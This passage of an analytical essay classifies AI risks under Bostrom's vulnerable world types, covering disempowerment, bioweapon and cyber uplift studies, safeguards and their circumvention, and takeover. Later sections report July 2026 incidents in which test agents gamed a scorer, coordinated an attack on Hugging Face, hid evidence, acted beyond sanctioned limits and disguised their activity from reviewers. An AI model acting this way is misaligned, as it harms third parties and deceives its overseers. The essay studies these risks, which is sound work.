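Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls its country's economy. He therefore expects different regions to follow different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as "global and permanent". They answer that states compete too, so a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. That is persuasive if automation brings a decisive military or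 economic advantage, but a cautious country could keep people in charge for a long time if automation brings only slightly faster growth.

Jedlička still thinks AI could set people who depend on it for their living against people it has harmed, and that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. A violent conflict of this kind might be devastating, but it would not be the gradual accumulation of small harms that defines Type-2b.

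The world has a mixed record on problems of this kind. Bostrom notes that countries successfully dealt with the depletion of the ozone layer by agreeing to phase out the chemicals responsible, CFCs, but that their efforts against global warming do not inspire confidence. AI looks more like fossil fuels than CFCs, because nearly every firm could have a use for it.

### What employment figures could show

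If firms replace people with AI on a large scale, employment figures should eventually show it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms will invest less in human skills once they expect AI to take over a task, so a fall in entry-level hiring would fit the early stage of their account.

Such a fall would be worrying for the people concerned, but it might barely change total employment. For example, if beginners in the jobs most exposed to AI made up 2 per cent of all employees and a fifth of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by only 0.4 per cent, even if none of those who lost their jobs found other work.

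It would also be very weak evidence of devastation. A loss of entry-level jobs is far from a loss of human control over the economy, and further still from a loss of control over the state. Good employment figures are not strong evidence of safety either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse before it takes over the last ones, so someone watching wages would see nothing wrong until quite late.

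Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence more directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch is made by people. A lasting fall in labour's share of GDP, after a century at around 60 per cent, would also be stronger evidence of declining human influence than a fall in entry-level hiring. Even then, people might keep considerable influence through their votes and any property they owned.

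## The view that AI misuse is a Type-1 vulnerability

Type-1 is the only one of Bostrom's types that requires somebody who wants to devastate civilization, which firms automating their work and states racing for an advantage do not. People who classify AI misuse as Type-1 fear that AI could give a lone fanatic or a small cult the abilities of a team of specialists, mainly in biology and cyberattacks. Among Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom worries most about biotechnology, and warns that do-it-yourself tools might let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions. Calling AI misuse a Type-1 vulnerability means applying his definition to evidence that mostly appeared after he wrote it.

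Some AI misuse falls outside Type-1. If a government used AI to develop a biological weapon because it feared a rival's, it would have an ordinary motive, and the case would fall under Type-2a. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report by The Guardian, says that experts see the more immediate risk in organizations that already have the means to develop such weapons. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says in it that AI would amplify these organizations' expertise but not remove the need for it. The Type-1 argument depends on AI helping people who lack that expertise.

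Such people would have to come from the apocalyptic residual, which is small but real. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

### How easy an attack has to be

Biology and cyber attack are at opposite ends of Bostrom's trade-off, in which a more destructive attack need not be as easy.

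A single successful biological attack might be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years once five semi-skilled people could make a pathogen capable of this. AI could make it easier by teaching the five what they don't know, or by reducing the number of people needed. Suppose a plotter has to recruit four others, each with a one-in-five chance of giving the plot away. Only 41 per cent of such plots would stay secret. If AI could replace all four recruits, there would be no recruits to leak the plot, though the company running the AI might notice it.

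Many more people are willing to carry out cyber attacks, but each attack usually does much less damage. Bostrom notes that hackers already disable city services to extort money, and that others act from political conviction or curiosity. He expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon. World GDP is a little over $100 trillion a year, so losing half of it for a decade would cost at least $500 trillion. Reaching that total would take 50,000 attacks that each caused $10 billion in damage, or about 14 a day for ten years.

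An attack that cut off a continent's electricity for months would be far worse than that average. But criminals seeking a ransom need victims who can still pay, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses. Cyberattacks are therefore the weaker candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability, unless AI lets small groups cause widespread damage that lasts for years.

### Counting the attackers

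The arithmetic for "easy nukes", with N capable people and a fraction p whom nothing would deter, carries over to AI, except that an attempt may fail. If each attempt independently has a chance s of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks is pNs, and the chance of at least one is about

1 − e^(−pNs)

The table assumes that one person in a million is undeterrable.

| People with the capability | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of a success if 5% of attempts work | Chance of a success if 1% work |
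|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.9% | 39% | 10% |
| 100 million | 100 | Virtually certain | 99% | 63% |

All three inputs are unknown. One in a million is a convenient guess, and if the true fraction is one in ten million, every row applies to a population ten times as large. The fraction could also change. Bostrom suggests people would be more likely to think of such an attack after someone had carried one out. The people who gain the ability through AI may also differ from those who have it now, since today's specialists have spent years in training and often had to pass security checks.

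Estimates of N, the number of people with the capability, depend heavily on what counts as having it. In a passage reproduced in Armageddon Prose's *AI DIY Bioweapons, International Law, and the Problem of Attribution*, AI Frontiers contrasts a few hundred virologists from top programmes with the hundreds of millions of people who might get similar skills from language models. If one in a million capable people would attack, the expected number of attackers would rise from almost zero to several hundred. But this calculation counts everyone with access to a chatbot as able to do what a virologist does.

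The chance of success also depends on what counts as success. To devastate civilization, a single attack would have to kill about 1.2 billion people or do comparable damage, so an attack that killed thousands would not count. Many smaller attacks could together devastate civilization, as in the "easy nukes" scenario, but the expected number of successful attacks would then have to be far higher than one.

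### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

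The models help novices with written problems too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems to solve at a computer. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

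Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, each participant worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but did not explain how to reach them. The participants used a virus that laboratories use to carry genes and that cannot reproduce by itself.

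The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Even so, only 5.2 per cent of the participants with models (four people) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (five people) of those with the internet only. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The models may still have helped a little. Of the participants who had them, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those who did not, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher with the models. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence after the trial and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval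 from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have somewhat reduced participants' chance of success, or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the much lower rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models were useless.

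Hong and colleagues' study is better evidence against a very large effect. Its estimate for the whole core sequence was a 1.3-fold improvement, with an upper limit of about 2.4. Every row of the table above involves an effect at least as large as a tenfold change in the chance of success, so a 2.4-fold improvement would make a safe world vulnerable only if that world was already close to the threshold.

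However, the 5 per cent success rate is not an estimate of s. The trial supplied a laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately, whereas an attacker would have to arrange everything and make the whole process work. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might be more determined than a paid volunteer.

### Whether newer models would do better

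One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a deadly virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

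But poor advice also seems to have been part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For a task that required choosing pieces of DNA and joining them together, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded. That is 21 per cent of the 56, which had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle, but 41 per cent of the 29.

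Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures and handle badly written questions better. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

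*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that models have recently improved most on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. Both are reasons to expect a bigger effect from newer models. However, no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, and the 2025 trial is a reason not to predict laboratory results from written tests.

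Experts also overestimated the AI group's results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the trial's results from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' median was 40 per cent.

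Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned the results. It rose to 0.7 per cent when they imagined a new trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. At 0.7 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such outbreak in a century would be about one-half. But Bostrom's threshold is about 12,000 times higher than 100,000 deaths, so even this imagined result would not show that devastation was extremely likely.

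### What developers' warnings mean

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. That is a sensible reason to add safeguards, but it does not show that AI misuse is a Type-1 vulnerability. Type-1 requires devastation to be extremely likely, and a company could fail to rule out a risk that it considered quite small.

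Anthropic's 2026 thresholds distinguish help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. An attack with a known agent could be horrific and still kill far less than 15 per cent of humanity, as the Spanish flu did. A novel agent might be worse, but designing one would probably take more expertise, so fewer people could try. The strongest case for Type-1 would be a model that gave novices both kinds of help, because help with known weapons does more to increase the number of possible attackers and help with novel ones does more to increase the harm each could do.

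OpenAI's 2026 decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability is a stronger warning than a failure to rule out a dangerous capability. It still does not establish a Type-1 vulnerability, because the rating covers what the model can do, not how many people could misuse it. That number depends on who has access and how well the restrictions work.

Outside experts and developers disagree about what dangerous-looking chatbot answers prove. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was testing a chatbot when it described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and volunteered further steps towards an attack. In Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, Alex Sanderford of Anthropic replies that plausible text is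 very different from what someone would need to act. For novices using mid-2025 models, the laboratory trial supports him. His reply will become less convincing if chatbots' advice becomes more accurate.

### Is the black ball the AI or the pathogen?

In the biological case, AI helps somebody make a pathogen, and the pathogen does the damage. The combination fits Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability better than either does alone, because the pathogen has the destructiveness that the definition requires and AI contributes some of the ease.

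If biological tools became cheap and simple enough for novices to use without AI, biology would be the black ball, and AI would only have made it dangerous sooner. If AI were the only thing novices could not do without, controlling it would be enough to remove the vulnerability. As long as an attacker needs both AI and biological materials, society can also protect itself by controlling the materials. According to a report in Science listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the United States has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organization RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining restrictions on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

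Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people would not own the synthesis machines. Many AI companies already work similarly. They run a model on their own computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The company can refuse a request, record it and close the user's account.

Such safeguards have to be very reliable if many people could otherwise attack. If ten attackers are expected, blocking 90 per cent of them still lets one through on average, and there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Blocking 99 per cent reduces that chance to 10 per cent. The safeguards would also raise many false alarms. If one user in a million is an attacker, a filter that wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 will flag about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker.

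The safeguards of mid-2025 fell well short of this standard. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potentially dangerous uses. One expert quoted by SFist compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". But monitoring can catch people whom a refusal does not stop. Digi24 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some found ways around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests, which Anthropic treated as a warning sign. In one case, the researchers were planning experiments to help a bird flu virus spread among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so a suspicious request can be innocent.

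Safeguards on hosted models also do not protect against misuse of an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Safeguards could keep AI a gray ball if imperfect protection is enough, as it seems to have been in mid-2025, when novices achieved little even with the classifiers switched off. If later models require safeguards that stop virtually every attacker, those safeguards would be the kind of preventive policing that Bostrom's default condition lacks. AI, or its combination with biology, would then be a black ball that society had stabilized, but only for as long as the safeguards held.

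## The view that AI speeds up the discovery of other dangerous technologies

Most misuse of today's AI would involve dangers specialists already know about, but more capable AI might also discover new ones. On this view, AI is more a faster way of drawing balls from Bostrom's urn than a ball itself, and the type of vulnerability depends on the technology discovered. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would be Type-1, and a technology that made it advantageous to strike first would be Type-2a.

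This classification of the discoveries applies Bostrom's definitions, but the underlying argument comes mainly from Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, who does not use the four types. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, assumes that somebody has built a superintelligence that can act in the physical world as well as think. He argues that the basic danger is the power it would confer, whether people or machines use that power.

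### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, cheap technology that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage, and that would be almost impossible to govern. This is narrower than Bostrom's black ball, which may be expensive and difficult. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, whereas Nielsen suggests more than 90 per cent. A recipe for ruin would therefore be an extreme case of Type-1.

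Nobody yet knows of such a recipe. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen imagines a planet where one exists but the inhabitants have no way to suspect it. The air is carbon dioxide, and the sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants may never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once somebody knew enough chemistry to light it, the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, and the story is no evidence that Earth has a similar weakness. But it illustrates why having survived so far offers little reassurance if the danger requires knowledge that people do not yet have.

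Nielsen argues that something so easy need not have happened already by accident, because matter can be arranged in so many ways that chance has tried only a tiny fraction of them, even in billions of years. Someone who understands the subject can look where the dangerous arrangements are likely to be.

Someone who knows how to build a weapon may still be unable to build it. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to obtain. A cheap way to make the material would greatly increase the danger, while more designs would add little to it.

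### Why an obedient AI might not be safe

Even a perfectly aligned AI, one that always does what it is meant to do, might not keep people safe. Suppose two hostile governments each have a perfectly obedient superintelligence, and each orders it to destroy the enemy and protect its own citizens. If attack is much easier than defence, each AI will destroy the enemy but fail to protect its own side.

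Developers could instead build AI that refuses dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that such restrictions would last. He thinks any deep understanding of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Armed forces, and people who object to limits on what an AI may tell them, will want systems without the restrictions, and they can reuse many of the techniques that went into the restricted ones. Nielsen adds that understanding reality is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

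The evidence supports Nielsen best for models that anyone can download. He cites a 2023 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who made an open-weight language model far more helpful with dangerous pathogens by spending only a few hundred dollars on extra training. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen sees a similar weakness in Evo 2, a biological model from the Arc Institute. Its developers trained it on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect people, animals or plants, and it performed very badly when users asked it for viruses that infect humans. Nielsen is almost certain that further training could undo this safeguard, and the developers urge caution about such training. Some people would have a legitimate reason to do it, because gene therapies often use viruses to deliver genes.

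Outsiders cannot so easily retrain a model that stays on its developer's computers. In that case, Nielsen's argument depends on how soon somebody else can build an equally capable model without the restrictions. He concedes that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, but he expects cheaper ones to follow.

Nielsen also argues that alignment research can hasten the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped to start a heavily funded race to superintelligence. He compares alignment to arm strength in an Olympic swimmer, who probably needs it but will swim badly after training nothing else. Companies will pay for alignment anyway because customers want AI that behaves well, so he thinks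 people worried about safety should usually work on governance and on defences outside the companies.

He also says that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. This is much harder to support than the claim that alignment is not enough, because it is true only if the harm from faster progress outweighs the accidents that alignment work prevents, and nobody has measured either.

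### The arithmetic of faster draws

Small risks accumulate over repeated draws from the urn, as they do across developers. If one draw in 1,000 is black, independently of the others, the chance of at least one black ball is 9.5 per cent over 100 draws and 63 per cent over 1,000. A civilization that makes ten draws a year takes a century to reach 1,000, but only a decade if AI raises the rate to 100 a year. People then have a tenth of the time to prepare, although the chance per draw and the chance over 1,000 draws stay the same.

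Faster discovery also makes warnings less useful. If researchers can see a black ball coming 50 draws ahead, they have five years to act at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

Nielsen thinks people will never invent most possible technologies, because there are far too many. If so, AI could lead to discoveries that nobody would otherwise have made, as well as speeding up those that were bound to happen. People would also have some choice about which technologies to pursue.

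AI might also change the chance per draw if people use it to search for something in particular. For a group looking for weapons, the chance of a black ball might be one in 100 per draw, and 100 draws would then give a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A group looking for vaccines could improve its odds of finding one in the same way.

How much AI will speed up discovery is uncertain. Nielsen points out that AlphaFold and similar systems, trained on public data, outdid the best human scientists at designing proteins. But in early 2026 he described only very early signs of a wider acceleration, and he found that biologists disagreed sharply about how soon AI would be able to design living things from scratch. AI companies already take credit for advances in medicine, but Nielsen doubts they will accept responsibility if somebody else's model, built partly on their know-how, produces something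 dangerous.

### Drawing the protective balls first

Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A defence should ideally arrive before the technology it protects against, or as soon as possible afterwards. This requires some idea of how dangerous a technology will be before anyone discovers it.

Suppose one draw in 1,000 is black, as before, and nine in 1,000 produce a defence that would make the black ball harmless. There is then a 90 per cent chance that a defence comes out first. Speeding up every kind of discovery equally does not change this figure.

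However, people also have to build the defence and put it to use. Let b be the chance that a draw is black, w the chance that it is protective, r the number of draws a year, and L the years needed to put the defence in place. The chance that it is ready in time is

w/(w + b) × (1 − b)^(rL)

The table gives the results for b = 0.001 and w = 0.009.

| Draws a year | Defence takes 10 years to put in place | Defence takes 1 year |
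|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 89% |
| 100 | 33% | 81% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 33% |

The chance stays at 81 per cent if AI makes both discovery and deployment ten times faster, but falls to 33 per cent if it speeds up only discovery, even though most of the important discoveries are protective.

Nielsen expects deployment to lag, because defence often requires the whole of society to change, and institutions change slowly. His favourite example is fire. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost about $55 billion to fire, together roughly 1.9 per cent of GDP. People rely on building materials, alarms and fire codes, which took a very long time to develop, rather than trying to invent a match that cannot burn down a house. AI might design a better air filter in a day, but fitting it in every building would take much longer.

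The model also assumes that a defence is possible. Bostrom warns that if destruction keeps its advantage over defence even when technology is fully mature, good timing would only postpone the disaster, though he notes that many people would still prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones were dead.

Delay is more useful if a dangerous technology is difficult to use at first. Bostrom suggests that for several years only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use it, which would give society time to screen those people and prepare more lasting protection. AI that made the technology easier to use would shorten this period too.

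Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response is that people have usually dealt with such problems as they arose. He accepts that for every failure like asbestos or leaded petrol, institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of other inventions. He expects this to keep working in the short term, while AI produces new medicines and materials. But a good record is only modest evidence against a rare disaster. If one ball in 1,000 is black, there is a 61 per cent chance of drawing 500 balls without getting a black one.

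### Whether AI could recognize a black ball

An AI that can discover a dangerous technology may also be able to foresee it. Its developers could train it to warn people, or to refuse research that society is not ready for. Human scientists have sometimes done this. In 2024, researchers who had been working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such organisms. Many of the researchers publicly abandoned the work.

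Warnings can also backfire. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade his colleagues to keep such ideas secret. Later he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the danger, and the American government responded by building the bomb as quickly as it could. Nielsen thinks that early warnings about AI similarly inspired some of the people who started the leading AI companies.

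Refusal could be very effective if every AI in use did it. If it avoided nine black balls in ten, the chance of drawing one would fall to one in 10,000 per draw, and the risk over 1,000 draws would fall from 63 per cent to 9.5 per cent. That would offset a tenfold increase in speed. But if a tenth of the draws came from AI that didn't refuse, the risk would be 17 per cent, and that tenth would account for more than half of it. Nielsen has a similar doubt about proposals for provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if no bad actors built their own superintelligences.

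One aligned superintelligence might become powerful enough to stop anyone from building an unrestrained one. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, argues that if a single system is going to dominate the world, the goal is to align it. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that the market would supply it without much help. Byrnes has the stronger argument if the market's version of alignment would not be reliable enough for a system that nobody could later correct. In Bostrom's terms, an aligned dominant system would stabilize the world, so its success would not refute his hypothesis.

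### Takeover without a new invention

AI systems might also take over using technology much like today's. If they acted together and ran enough of the world's robots, power stations and supply chains, they could cut off people's food and electricity without discovering anything new. Controls on dangerous research would do little to prevent this.

Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of his argument, in which superintelligence is itself a kind of recipe for ruin. This stretches the term, since a recipe for ruin is supposed to be cheap and simple. Superintelligence fits Bostrom's definition of a black ball better, because a black ball can be expensive. AI would then be a black ball as well as a way of drawing others, and its type in Bostrom's typology would depend on whether its makers would have built it without rivals.

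Nielsen has a practical reason for giving takeover less attention. He has found that people who cannot imagine machines escaping human control often dismiss existential risk from AI altogether, although they might take a cheap new weapon seriously. But if takeover is the more likely disaster, alignment deserves more effort than he recommends, even if that work speeds up progress somewhat.

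## The view that AI agents fit none of the four types

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why, and in an AI takeover the technology itself would do the damage. All four of his types treat technology as something people use. A Type-1 technology is "easy to use", a Type-2 technology changes what people or governments gain from harmful acts, and even a Type-0 disaster begins when responsible people decide to go ahead with a technology. The view that AI agents fall outside this scheme comes from applying his definitions to a technology that can make and carry out plans, and Bostrom does not suggest it himself.

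### Motives that are not human

The third feature of Bostrom's default condition is a "recognizably human" range of motives among a large population of individuals and states. AI appears in his paper mostly as equipment, such as software that monitors camera feeds or an AI police force that obeys a ruler.

Suppose AI agents came to do most of the world's work, and many of them pursued aims that no person would recognize. The default condition, read literally, would no longer hold, because it requires a recognizably human range of motives. Bostrom lists a change in motives as one way to stabilize the world, but he is thinking of people becoming more peaceful or generous, and the agents' unfamiliar aims would not make anyone safer. He predicts devastation only while the default condition lasts, so his hypothesis would not cover such a world.

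### The incidents of July 2026

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents did harmful things that nobody had told them to do. In the first, OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity tasks when many of them broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up ways to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack (688, according to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack, says report*).

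*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the agents had already found a way to cheat on their tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to check that they had reached each answer in the intended way, so most of the attackers were looking for information about the scorer that would help them fool it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had originally assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

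The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board in less than a week. According to The Standard, one agent acted as ringleader and gave the others hundreds of instructions, though nobody had assigned it that role. Many agents wrote that the attack was not part of their test, but nearly all of those agents joined in anyway. Some used the last of their computing allowance to try out ideas for the group. Cotra adds that several volunteered for experiments that ended their runs early.

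Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide or erase evidence. Cotra thinks they were trying to deceive the scorer, although it may look like they feared getting caught by people. The same tricks could have misled a human reviewer.

The second incident happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These figures imply that Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

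In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It could not tell when the agents understood that their targets were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test.

The agents' motive in both cases seems to have been to complete or pass a test. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), a fitting term for granting a wish in a way nobody wanted. The people running the tests had also made this behavior more likely. A security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* blames about 200 impossible tasks that researchers had set. AISI had allowed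 internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and errors in its instructions sometimes made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Both incidents fell far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but they give some evidence of how AI agents might behave as actors, which makes it easier to judge how well each type fits.

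### Agents as part of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom defines the apocalyptic residual by what its members would do, so an AI agent that would destroy civilization could arguably belong to it. However, he expects a residual because people vary so much that a small fraction of them will do almost any terrible thing. Copies of one AI model may vary much less than people do.

Suppose a million people are able to destroy a city, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to. The chance of at least one attacker is 63 per cent, and there will rarely be more than three. Now suppose a million copies of one AI model have the same ability, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them are willing; otherwise none are. The average number of attackers is one in both cases, but with the AI model the chance of any attack is one in a million, and if it happens there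 are a million attackers.

Real agents seem to fall in between. Mythos 5's behavior varied between runs at AISI, but the runs were not fully independent because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Bostrom also describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which even a very unwise act becomes likely if many actors share a goal, judge the situation differently and can each act alone. For example, if each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting an attack, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one did. At Hugging Face, hundreds of other agents joined the attack after it started, and none of them needed to want to destroy anything. Type-1 depends on a rare motive, but the motive to finish a task is common among AI agents because developers train them to do so.

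### Agents as powerful actors

If power helps with almost any objective, as Carlsmith argues, AI systems with very different aims could all have a reason to seek it. This shared motive suggests Type-2a, in which the incentives would move a wide range of normally motivated actors. A single system might be capable enough to count as a powerful actor, or many weaker systems might together count as one.

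An agreement that everyone trusted would remove a Type-2a danger, but an AI system that expected to get what it wanted by taking over might have no reason to accept one. Better coordination among AI systems could also make a takeover easier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more dangerous because they cooperated well.

"Incentive" also means something different for an AI agent. A government mostly has to accept its rival's aims, but a developer can use training and the choice of tasks to influence what its agents pursue, and can try to remove an incentive that causes trouble. The Hugging Face attack shows that this influence is imperfect, since OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill and the agents tried to fool the scorer.

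### Agents as a multitude

The Hugging Face attack resembles a small Type-2b case in that hundreds of agents each did a little, but the agents behaved in nearly the opposite way to the drivers in "worse global warming", who have no common plan and would each be glad if the others drove less. Cotra found that the agents took on parts of shared projects, often did not benefit individually, and did not leave the work to others.

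It is also unclear how many actors there were. If 700 copies of a model work on one plan, one could count 700 actors or a single actor. This question hardly arises for people, but the choice between Type-2a and Type-2b depends on the answer.

Type-2b would fit better if millions of agents worked for different owners and each took a slightly harmful action that made its owner money. But the owners rather than the agents would then have the incentive, as firms do when they replace people with AI in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

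### Agents as a hidden flaw

Type-0 comes closest to fitting. Nobody at OpenAI or AISI wanted the agents to attack anyone, and AISI says it did not expect anything so severe. If a much more capable system caused a disaster after cautious developers had tested it in good faith, Bostrom's definition would cover their mistake.

That label would describe little of what happened next. When people publicly challenged its code, AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity, whereas a strangelet does not change its behaviour when somebody tries to stop it. A disaster of this kind would depend on a contest between people and the AI system, so the same hidden flaw might be fatal or trivial.

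Testing is also a less straightforward remedy, because a tester generally has to let an agent act to find out what it will do. In both July incidents, the harmful activity happened during a test.

### Deterring and policing software

Bostrom's remedies also assume human actors. Punishment already fails to deter the apocalyptic residual, and it is unclear what would count as punishing software.

Let G be what an agent's aim gains if a forbidden act succeeds, k the chance that somebody catches the agent, and L what its aim loses if they do. An agent that weighs these up holds back only if

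kL > (1 − k)G

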